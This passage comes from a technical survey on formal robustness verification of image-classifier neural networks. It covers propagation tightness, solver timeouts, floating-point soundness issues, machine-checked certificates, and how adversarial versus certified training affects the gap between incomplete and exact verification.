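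In a ReLU network τ varies from input to input, and finding the smallest output box requires mixed-integer programming. Mao and colleagues therefore defined a local version. Very close to an input $x$, no neuron switches state, provided that none of them sits exactly at zero, and the network is linear. Let $D^{(k)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer $k$ that is active at $x$ and a 0 for each inactive one. The last layer has no ReLU, so $D^{(L)}$ has only ones on its diagonal. Local tightness is then

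$$\tau(x) = \frac{\left|D^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}\right| \mathbf{1}}{D^{(L)} |W^{(L)}| \cdots D^{(1)} |W^{(1)}|\, \mathbf{1}},$$

with one ratio per output, as before. For $h_1 + h_2$ in the two-neuron network, τ is 1/2 at $x = (0.5, 0)$, where both neurons are active. At $x = (0, 0.5)$ only $h_1$ is active, nothing can cancel, and τ is 1.

The formula is exact for balls so small that no neuron switches, and approximate for larger ones. Mao and colleagues tested the approximation on a small convolutional MNIST network, trained once with PGD and once with interval bounds, both at ε = 0.05. They computed the true τ with mixed-integer programming. The formula's mean relative error was at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. They expect the formula to stay accurate because only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii usually studied. But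 in the adversarially trained convolutional network described earlier, Tjeng and colleagues could not prove stability for 11% of the neurons at ε = 0.1, so the error could be larger there.

A low τ does not by itself mean that a verifier misses robust images. In one small network that Mao and colleagues drew, the true minimum margin over the region is 0.3 and the interval bound is −0.6, so intervals fail to certify a robust input. Adding 1 to the correct class's score would raise the bound to 0.4, and intervals would certify the input, but τ would stay the same because neither box would change width. Tighter verifiers can also certify networks on which interval bounds are useless. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found networks with similar τ but very different certified accuracy. In one of its settings, certified accuracy rose steadily as τ fell, and the best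 networks had a τ close to 0. Measured values of τ range from about 0.001 to 0.98 depending on the training method, and in untrained networks τ shrinks quickly with depth.

### When the exact solver runs out of time

Complete verifiers usually run with a time limit, and if they leave any images undecided, the exact answer is known only to within a range. Suppose that, on the invented test set, the complete verifier proves 74 images robust, finds counterexamples for 18 (including the 10 that the network misclassifies anyway), and times out on 8. Robust accuracy then lies between 74% and 82%. If the 60 images that the incomplete verifier certified are among the 74, the accuracy gap is between 14 and 22 points, and the missed share is between 19% and 27%. A radius ratio also becomes a range, because after a timeout the true distance is known only to lie between the largest radius proved safe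 and the distance to the nearest counterexample found.

The width of the range depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on one certified-trained MNIST network with three solvers, allowing 1,200 seconds per image. The best earlier incomplete verifier had certified 94.18% of the images.

| Solver | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy gap of the incomplete verifier | Mean time per image |
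|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (commercial) | 95.62% | 1.44 points | 3.5 s |
| Cbc (open source) | 95.18–95.70% | 1.00–1.52 points | 18.9 s |
| GLPK (open source) | 92.70–96.50% | 0–2.32 points | 35.8 s |

With GLPK, the complete verifier proved only 92.70% of the images robust, fewer than the incomplete verifier did.

Excluding undecided images would bias the result, because they are not typical. GLPK left 3.80% of the images undecided, and Gurobi's answers imply that 23% of those were not robust, compared with 4.38% of the whole test set. Excluding them would give a robust accuracy of 96.36%, above the true 95.62%.

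Tjeng and colleagues reported their widest range for the gap on the 500-neuron MNIST network mentioned earlier, where the complete verifier timed out on 16.45% of the images. The network was trained to minimise a bound from a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix). The incomplete verifier based on that bound certified 65.23% of the images. The complete verifier could only narrow robust accuracy to between 69.19% and 85.64%, so the gap was between about 4 and 20 points. The complete verifier certified more images in total, but it timed out on 372 that the semidefinite method had certified.

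Those 372 images are robust if the semidefinite method is sound, so they can count towards the lower limit. With 10,000 test images, this raises the limit to 72.91% and narrows the gap to between 7.7 and 20.4 points. Pooling proofs this way requires no new verification runs when both sets of results already exist. Tjeng and colleagues narrowed the range much further by setting the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Timeouts fell to 3.23% and clean accuracy hardly changed. However, this produces a different network, whose gap may not match the original's.

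Newer verifiers have not removed the problem, because researchers now apply them to harder networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for six networks from recent certified training. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and won that year's competition. With 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it certified 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%, so the robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. On a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

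### Real arithmetic and rounding

Even when the solver finishes, its answer is "exact" only for a network computed with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round after almost every operation. This rounding affects both the verifier and the network it verifies.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to produce false proofs from Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier. They started with images that the verifier had proved robust and darkened each one until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then used the verifier to find an image in the ball with a margin very close to the minimum. They changed that image by tiny random amounts, staying inside the ball, to look for a version that an implementation of the network misclassified. They tried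 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, at least once on every implementation.

Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness to about one part in ten million to find these cases, so rounding probably changes a measured accuracy gap very little on ordinary test images. But larger errors do occur, and Jia and Rinard cite earlier benchmarks in which Reluplex and the verifier from Tjeng and colleagues both occasionally gave wrong answers.

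Looseness gives some protection here. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. An accuracy gap computed on the darkened images would count all 32 as robust inputs that CROWN missed, although some implementations misclassified images in the balls around them. But Jia and Rinard also built a network with very small score differences on which CROWN gave a false proof.

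One remedy is to have the solver output a certificate that a separate program checks with exact fractions. For a linear program, the certificate can be a list of non-negative multipliers. In the two-neuron example, adding the two upper-line inequalities and $x_1 \le ε$, each with multiplier 1, proves the LP bound of $3ε$. The proof is valid regardless of how the solver found the multipliers or how much it rounded. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Similar certificates prove that a case in a branch-and-bound search is impossible. Jia and Rinard point out that the neuron intervals that define the triangles also need exact or safely rounded arithmetic.

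Verifying a network with exact fractions does not account for rounding in the deployed network, which computes a slightly different function. In double-precision arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ equals 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ equals 1. The order of such sums depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sums like these into an MNIST network as hidden switches. The resulting networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. Every verifier they tested certified at least some of these networks incorrectly, including DeepPoly, whose bounds take rounding into account. These results show that a certificate for the real-number network may not hold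 for the deployed one, although they do not show that ordinary networks behave this way, since an attacker has to plant the switches.

Verifying the program that actually runs is possible in principle, but current tools often fail at it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks each. In their basic configurations, ESBMC solved 162 tasks, gave no wrong answers, and was inconclusive on the other 750, while CBMC solved 371 but reported nonexistent violations in 121 others.

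Rounding also complicates what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so two verifiers with contradictory answers could both be right. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie strictly within the input limits and recomputed its output in one fixed software environment. If the output met the conditions only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had proved the opposite. The true answer to most competition problems is unknown, so the organisers also include some with known answers, such as logical formulas translated into ReLU networks.

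### Machine-checked certificates

A bound can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug or analysed a different network from the one in use. Networks often pass through several file formats between training and verification, and a conversion can change a detail such as how a layer pads the edges of an image. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. Mao and colleagues' theorems about τ also have Lean proofs.

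TorchLean uses a single definition of a network to run it, compute bounds and state theorems about it. George and colleagues proved that their interval bounds are sound for this definition. Outside verifiers may propose tighter bounds, but these count as proved only after a checker in Lean confirms them. TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so theorems can refer to rounded numbers. It records explicitly the assumption that a particular processor or graphics card matches this model.

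Verification with this assurance is currently less precise and slower. On 30 MNIST verification problems, TorchLean's own interval bounds proved none and its version of CROWN proved 6. An external α-CROWN program found bounds tight enough to prove 13, but Lean had not checked them. Even the checked results used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which its core cannot verify, so they still rely on that arithmetic being correct. The bit-by-bit model avoids this dependence but is very slow. One stage of a separate experiment took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the model.

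These results concern incomplete bounds, and George and colleagues describe a full branch-and-bound verifier in Lean as ongoing work. A machine-checked figure for robust accuracy would need a checked proof for every case in the search on each robust image, but only a checked counterexample for each image that is not robust.

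## Training method

A verifier can miss far more robust images on one network than on another with identical layers, because training affects how loose the verifier's bounds are. Ordinary training does not account for perturbations. Robust training tries to lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest training loss anywhere in the ball around an image. Computing that value is as hard as exact verification, so training methods approximate it.

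Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD to find a bad input $x_{\text{adv}}$ in the ball and minimises the loss there. Certified training takes a verifier's lower bounds on the margins and minimises the loss that the network would have if its margins really were that low. The true value lies between the two approximations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(x') \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}(x).$$

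Adversarial training can make a network robust while its bounds stay loose, because lowering the worst-case loss need not lower the verifier's upper bound on that loss. Certified training lowers the upper bound, which it can do either by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter.

Gowal and colleagues use interval bounds on the right-hand side and mix the result with the ordinary loss. Their training starts with the ordinary loss alone and a radius of zero, then moves gradually to equal weights and the full radius. It is also fast: for a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with the linear bounds of Wong and colleagues.

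### Gaps on networks with exact answers

For ordinary training, the exact comparison is the one described earlier, on two MNIST networks with only 20 neurons per layer. The best certified radius averaged less than half the true distance. Tjeng and colleagues took this as support for an earlier observation that incomplete verifiers give weak bounds on networks not optimised for those verifiers.

For adversarial and certified training, they compare the best previously published certified errors with their own exact results. The MNIST rows below all use ε = 0.1. "Wong–Kolter" refers to certified training with a linear bound that Wong and Kolter derived from the dual of the LP.

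| Network | Training | Certified error | Exact error | Accuracy gap (points) | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron, 400 ReLUs | Adversarial | 15.41% | 9.74% | 5.67 | 6.3% |
| MNIST convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Wong–Kolter | 5.82% | 4.38% | 1.44 | 1.5% |
| MNIST convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | Wong–Kolter | 4.45% | 2.73–2.74% | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| MNIST perceptron, 500 ReLUs | Semidefinite | 34.77% | 14.36–30.81% | 4.0–20.4 | 6–24% |
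| CIFAR-10 convolutional, 2/255 | Wong–Kolter | 53.59% | 49.84–50.20% | 3.4–3.8 | 7–8% |
| CIFAR-10 residual, 8/255 | Wong–Kolter | 78.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 0.9–1.2 | 4–5% |

The certified errors in the Wong–Kolter rows come from Wong and Kolter's bound, and the one in the semidefinite row comes from Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite bound. In those five cases, the verifier used the same bound that training had minimised. The certified error for the adversarially trained perceptron comes from Dvijotham and colleagues' verifier, which also works with a dual problem but was not used in training.

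On MNIST, the share of robust images that the verifier missed was about four times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the two Wong–Kolter networks. That fits the idea that networks adapt to the bound they are trained against, but minimising a bound during training evidently doesn't guarantee that it ends up tight. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the training bound still missed about 7% of the robust images, slightly more than Dvijotham's verifier missed on the adversarially trained perceptron. Pooling the proofs from both verifiers, as described earlier, narrows the gap in the semidefinite row to between 7.7 and 20.4 points, but even the lower end exceeds the gap after adversarial training.

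The table is also not a controlled experiment, because it compares perceptrons with convolutional networks and each group of researchers chose its own settings. Tjeng and colleagues trained the adversarial perceptron at a radius of 0.15, not 0.1, and added a penalty that pushes weights in the first layer towards zero. Their sparsification experiment suggests that such a penalty makes verification easier, so an adversarially trained network without it might have a larger gap.

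The two convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs come closest to a controlled comparison of training methods. The adversarially trained one had no earlier certificate, so its gap is unknown. Its exact error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. The Wong–Kolter network's is 4.38%, so either network could be the more robust.

### The same architecture with and without certified training

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on larger networks, using the same seven-layer convolutional architecture for both. For each dataset, De Palma trained one network with adversarial training and a second with certified training, adding a loss term that pulled the outputs of the second network's last hidden layer towards the first network's. De Palma then ran a complete branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test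 images, for up to 600 seconds each. The other columns cover the whole test set.

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial: clean | Attack | Certified | Certified training: clean | Attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
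| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network resists the attack slightly more often than the certified-trained one, but the verifier could prove only 1.2% of its images robust. Together, the attack and the verifier show only that its robust accuracy is between about 1% and 73%, so the low certified figure is not evidence that the network is fragile. The number of robust images an incomplete verifier would miss is also unknown, because there is no exact answer to compare against.

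Other researchers had the same difficulty. *CTBENCH* reports that a complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images on its adversarially trained networks. Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network whose error under PGD at ε = 0.1 was 1.34%, lower than the 2.11% of their interval-trained network. Their complete verifier could find only trivial bounds for the adversarially trained network.

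The TinyImageNet network is a partial exception, with 17.4% certified. De Palma trained it for longer than the CIFAR-10 networks and with a stronger penalty on the size of the weights. This may have made it easier to verify, though no experiment isolated the cause. If so, the measured gap of 5.67 points probably understates the typical gap for adversarial training, because it comes from a small network with many weights near zero. Adversarially trained networks without those advantages usually can't be included in the comparison.

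### Interval bounds on interval-trained networks

Interval bounds are the crudest standard bounds, but Gowal and colleagues found that they come close to exact verification on networks trained to minimise them. SVHN, in the table below, is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and radius | Interval error | Mixed-integer error | Gap (points) | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
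| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 | 0.7% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 | 2.8% |

The mixed-integer column gives an upper bound on the exact error. Gowal and colleagues gave the solver ten minutes per image. If it timed out, they tried the LP bound, and if that failed too, they counted the image as not robust. The true gaps may therefore be somewhat larger than those in the table. On MNIST at 0.1, PGD found misclassifications for 2.11% of the images, so the exact error is between 2.11% and 2.23%, and the gap is between 0.69 and 0.81 points.

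They did not list the timeouts behind each row, but they gave counts for a small MNIST network trained with linear bounds. The solver timed out on 3 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3. If it timed out about as often on the interval-trained networks, the correction would be small in absolute terms but large compared with gaps of 0.05 or 0.16 points.

CIFAR-10 at 2/255 stands out because interval bounds failed to certify nearly 12% of the images that the slower methods certified, even though training had minimised the interval bound. Gowal and colleagues also report that this was the only setting in which interval training produced a worse network than training with Wong and colleagues' linear bounds.

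### How training removes the looseness

Gowal and colleagues illustrated the adaptation using a toy network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained it on 13 points in a square, densely sampled the ball around one point, and plotted the real outputs with the interval box. The box was far too large at the start and shrank towards the real outputs during training.

The signs of the weights are part of the explanation. Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if it meets the condition described earlier for exact interval bounds, that no routes from an input to an output cancel. This greatly restricts what the network can compute. For example, if a propagation invariant network is linear, with two layers and no zero weights, and brightening either of two pixels raises the score of class A, then brightening the second pixel can lower the score of class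 B only if brightening the first does too. The same rule applies to every pair of pixels and every pair of classes.

No useful network satisfies this condition completely, but training can move a network towards it. Mao and colleagues proved a result of this kind about propagation tightness, τ, which is 1 when interval bounds are exact. Let $R(ε)$ be the average interval loss at radius ε and $\theta$ the weights. Under the conditions below,

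$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \big(R(ε) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta\, \tau \big\rangle \;\le\; 0.$$

The difference $R(ε) - R(0)$ is the part of the loss that comes from the perturbations. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so the inequality means that, to a first approximation, a small gradient descent step on this part cannot lower τ.

The conditions are demanding. The network has no ReLUs, its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and τ has the same value for every pairing of an input with an output. In addition, changing the weights must affect the interval widths proportionally more than the true widths. If $c$ is the ratio of the two sensitivities and $M$ is the distance that the most sensitive output can really move per unit of ε, the theorem requires

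$$2Mc(1 + c) \;\le\; 1 - c.$$

For $M = 10$, $c$ can be at most about 0.046, so the interval widths must be at least about 22 times as sensitive as the true widths. Much of the theorem's result follows from this assumption, because if a step shrinks the interval box by a larger proportion than the true box, their ratio τ has to rise. The theorem makes this mechanism precise, but the evidence that it operates in ReLU networks comes from measurements.

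Mao and colleagues measured τ on CIFAR-10 for a four-layer convolutional architecture and five training methods. PGD here means plain adversarial training and IBP means plain interval training. The other three fall in between:

- COLT runs attacks on regions that enclose the possible values of a hidden layer, and uses no interval bounds.
- IBP-R adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each unstable neuron with interval $[l, u]$, the penalty is proportional to $u\,|l|$, which is twice the area of the triangle in the LP bound.
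- SABR finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
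| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 2/255, the interval box is about 1,000 times the necessary width after adversarial training, but only about 1.25 times after interval training. The certified accuracies come from much stronger verifiers than intervals, so COLT can have a τ below 0.01 and a certified accuracy above 60%. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers, so small differences between those rows and the others may be due to the verifier or its time limit.

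A further experiment varied the size of SABR's box and the training radius separately. The size of the box largely determined τ, whatever the radius. This supports the view that minimising interval bounds, rather than robustness itself, raises τ.

### Fewer unstable neurons

Cancellation matters most for interval bounds. Linear bounds and the LP lose precision at unstable neurons instead, and training also changes how many neurons are unstable. In the two convolutional MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs, 11.4% of the neurons were unstable after adversarial training and 2.5% after Wong–Kolter training. The larger Wong–Kolter network had 0.6%. The perceptron trained with the semidefinite bound had 60%, which helps explain why both its certificate and its exact error were so uncertain.

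The bounds on the class scores followed the same pattern. Tjeng and colleagues used them to rule out an average of 6.6 of the nine rival classes for the smaller Wong–Kolter network, 3.1 for its adversarially trained counterpart, and none for the semidefinite network.

Counts of unstable neurons also depend on the verifier, because loose bounds make stable neurons look unstable. To separate this effect from actual instability, *CTBENCH* makes two estimates for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The lower estimate counts the neurons that switch between active and inactive among 50 random perturbations of an image, and the upper one counts the neurons that interval bounds cannot prove stable. The two estimates were 0.97% and 1.26% after plain interval training, and 1.53% and 3.42% after training with MTL-IBP, a newer method that relies much less on interval bounds. More than half of the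 neurons that seemed unstable in the MTL-IBP network may therefore have been stable.

### The paradox of certified training

Researchers have often found that tighter bounds during training produce worse networks, even though they approximate the worst-case loss more closely. Gowal and colleagues compared interval training with training on Wong and colleagues' linear bounds. They verified both kinds of network with the same mixed-integer procedure, so that neither was judged by its own training bound. On MNIST, the interval-trained networks had lower verified errors, 2.23% against 3.01% at a radius of 0.1 and 4.48% against 7.27% at 0.2.

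Jovanović and colleagues examined this puzzle in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). In Mao and colleagues' summary, tighter bounds make optimisation harder. *CTBENCH* attributes the difficulty to a loss that is discontinuous and too sensitive to changes in the weights. The jump in CROWN's lower bound on the two-neuron network is one such discontinuity. Gradient descent relies on small weight changes having small, predictable effects on the loss, so a jump gives it no useful direction. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

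Interval bounds are the loosest for an arbitrary network, but they become fairly tight after interval training. A bound's tightness at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to its tightness at the end.

The pattern has exceptions. When *CTBENCH* tuned the methods equally, training with the hybrid bound CROWN-IBP beat plain interval training by about one percentage point of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but was almost three points worse at 8/255. Researchers are also trying to make tighter bounds trainable, for example by smoothing the loss with random noise, but in 2025 *CTBENCH* still rated intervals the most effective bound for training.

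### Trading tightness for accuracy

In the table of τ values at 2/255, clean accuracy falls steadily from 81.2% to 63.0% as tightness (τ) rises from 0.001 to 0.803. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the restriction on signs. A network that must avoid cancellation can represent fewer functions, and many of the excluded functions would have classified images better.

They conclude that high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness. When they trained a seven-layer network with SABR at 2/255 and gradually shrank its box, τ fell while both clean and certified accuracy improved, until the box's radius was about 40% of the full radius and τ was near 0.5. *CTBENCH* reports a similar pattern, including the turning point, for several methods. Once the interval bounds had too little influence on training, clean accuracy continued to rise but the complete verifier could certify far fewer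 images.

The results at the larger radius are stronger evidence that tightness helps. At 8/255 in the same table, SABR and plain interval training, with τ above 0.9, certified about 31% of the images, while COLT and IBP-R, with τ below 0.13, certified less than 28%. Loose bounds hurt certification more at larger radii, and the complete verifiers could not fully compensate.

Newer methods turn this trade-off into a setting. De Palma describes a family called expressive losses, in which a number α moves the loss continuously from pure adversarial training at α = 0 to pure certified training at α = 1. MTL-IBP is a simple example:

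$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}(x).$$

The best settings in *CTBENCH* for CIFAR-10 were α = 0.01 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. At α = 0.01, the interval bound has a weight of only 1%, so it mildly constrains adversarial training. The resulting network is meant to be simple enough for branch-and-bound to verify afterwards, even if its interval bounds are loose.

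### Cheap and complete certificates for the same networks

*CTBENCH* provides data on how this affects cheap certificates. It includes six networks with the same seven-layer architecture, trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and verified in three ways. The complete verifier, MN-BaB, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. One of the training methods, TAPS, uses interval bounds for the early layers and an attack for the rest. Another, STAPS, combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

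| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

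The complete verifier timed out on some images, so its figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy. Attacks showed that the true values are at most 0.1 to 3.3 points higher, so the table's accuracy gaps for the incomplete verifiers are quite precise. The gap for interval bounds is about 2 points after plain interval training and at least 63 points after MTL-IBP, where they fail to certify about 99% of the robust images.

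Ranking the six networks by their interval certificates exactly reverses the complete verifier's ranking, so someone who relied on interval bounds alone would choose the network that the complete verifier ranks last. CROWN-IBP gives the same reversed order except that it swaps the top two networks. These results cover only one architecture at one radius, but they show that a higher certificate from an incomplete verifier does not always mean a more robust network, even among networks with certified training.

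Unstable neurons can't explain such a large difference for intervals, because the share that actually switches under random perturbations only varies from about 1.0% to 1.5% between the networks. Cancellation is the more likely reason, since the newer methods allow τ to fall. CROWN-IBP recovers some of the loss because its final backward pass keeps track of cancellation, but it still takes the interval for every hidden neuron from IBP. Full CROWN or the LP bound might therefore do considerably better on these networks, but the table doesn't include either.

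De Palma's experiments with the extra loss term suggest that tuning a network for an incomplete verifier can make it worse for a complete one, and vice versa. As the weight on that term grew at 2/255, the share of images certified by the better of CROWN and intervals rose and then fell. The share certified by branch-and-bound did the same but peaked at a higher weight.

Complete verification is slow. For the full CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, *CTBENCH* needed about 36 hours on one graphics card for the interval-trained network and 75 hours for MTL-IBP. De Palma estimated 30 hours for a network trained with the extra term and 20 hours for one trained without it, although training either took less than five. A benchmark needs this verification only once, but De Palma points out that branch-and-bound is too slow to certify inputs one by one as they reach a system in use, where only a fast certificate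 may be available. For that purpose the interval-trained network, with 54.22% certified by intervals, is far more useful than the MTL-IBP network, with 0.62%, even though the complete verifier proved the MTL-IBP network more robust.

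## How much of the gap a better solver can remove

Linear bounds miss robust images for two reasons. They only approximate the LP bound, so they fail on some images that the LP would certify. The LP uses triangles instead of real ReLUs, so it fails on others. If $E$ is the error that each method reports on a test set, the gap splits into

$$E_{\text{linear}} - E_{\text{exact}} = (E_{\text{linear}} - E_{\text{LP}}) + (E_{\text{LP}} - E_{\text{exact}}).$$

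A better solver for the same relaxation can reduce the gap by at most $E_{\text{linear}} - E_{\text{LP}}$. Removing the rest requires a tighter relaxation or branching. Salman and colleagues measured both parts by solving the LP exactly for every neuron, in experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time.

### One limit for primal and dual methods

Salman and colleagues first worked out which verifiers the LP bound limits. Their framework covers every method that keeps a network's linear layers as they are and replaces each activation $h = \sigma(z)$ with a pair of inequalities,

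$$\underline{\sigma}(z) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \overline{\sigma}(z),$$

where the lower function is convex and the upper one concave. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly use a straight line for each. The tightest possible pair for a ReLU gives the triangle.

Other verifiers work with a dual problem. They replace some constraints with penalties for violating them, which makes the problem easier to solve. Any choice of penalty weights gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for weights that make it tight. Wong and Kolter applied this idea to the relaxed network. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to the original network with its exact ReLUs, which might seem to avoid the triangle's looseness.

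Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound for the relaxed network equals the optimum of the relaxation, and that the best dual bound for the original network equals the optimum of the tightest relaxation. Given the same neuron intervals, all these methods therefore share one limit, which for ReLU networks is the LP bound. The result also covers sigmoid and tanh activations, and max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

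The two-neuron network shows why real ReLUs don't help. Suppose that a dual method ignores the equations $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and charges a price μ for violating each. Its bound on $h_1 + h_2$ is

$$\max_{x}\; \mu\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_1 - x_2) \;+\; 2 \max_{-2ε \le z \le 2ε} \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mu z\big).$$

At μ = 1/2, the first term is $ε$ and the second is $2ε$, which gives the LP bound of $3ε$ again. No other multipliers give a lower value. The second term uses the real ReLU, but the expression in brackets is linear in $z$ and $h$, so its maximum on the ReLU's graph is the same as on the whole triangle. A linear function on a triangle always reaches its maximum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph.

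### Splitting the gap at a radius of 0.1

The networks in the table below are MNIST perceptrons with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each row is a different network, trained and tested at the same radius. The linear bound is Wong and Kolter's. The exact errors come from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, with a limit of one hour per image. Where the verifier timed out, the table gives a range.

| Training and radius | Clean error | Linear | LP | Exact | Gap of linear bound (points) | Removed by LP (points) | Share removed |
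|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 1.53% | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% | 7.6–9.2 | 3.36 | 36–44% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 1.62% | 33.09% | 23.29% | 6.11–11.38% | 21.7–27.0 | 9.80 | 36–45% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 3.33% | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% | 37.0–55.1 | 9.75 | 18–26% |
| Wong–Kolter, 0.1 | 4.09% | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 3.87 | 1.08 | 28% |
| Wong–Kolter, 0.2 | 15.72% | 41.67% | 37.50% | 36.33% | 5.34 | 4.17 | 78% |
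| Wong–Kolter, 0.3 | 39.22% | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 7.00 | 6.68 | 95% |
| Wong–Kolter, 0.4 | 67.97% | 87.89% | 83.62% | 83.17% | 4.72 | 4.27 | 90% |

At a radius of 0.1, the full LP removes 9.75 points of the adversarially trained network's gap and leaves between 27 and 45 points. It certifies 38.4% of the test images, although at least 65.6% are robust, so it fails to certify between 41% and 54% of the robust images. The Wong–Kolter network's gap is about a tenth as large, at 3.87 points, of which the LP removes 1.08. The relaxation therefore accounts for most of the gap on both networks.

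The adversarially trained network's gap is also much larger than the 5.67 points that Tjeng and colleagues found at the same radius with a different verifier. This supports the suspicion that their figure, which came from a network with many weights near zero, understates the usual gap after adversarial training.

The LP in this experiment recomputes the interval of every hidden neuron, while the linear method uses its own looser intervals. The points that the LP removes therefore come from both better intervals and a better final step. Linear methods with better slopes than Wong and Kolter's could also remove some of these points without solving an LP.

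### Certified training at larger radii

Salman and colleagues concluded that solving the LP exactly doesn't significantly close the gap, and that the relaxation is an inherent barrier to tight verification. The ordinarily trained networks fit this conclusion, and their gaps were wide at even smaller radii. The adversarially trained networks also fit it, since the relaxation accounts for more than half of the gap in all three rows.

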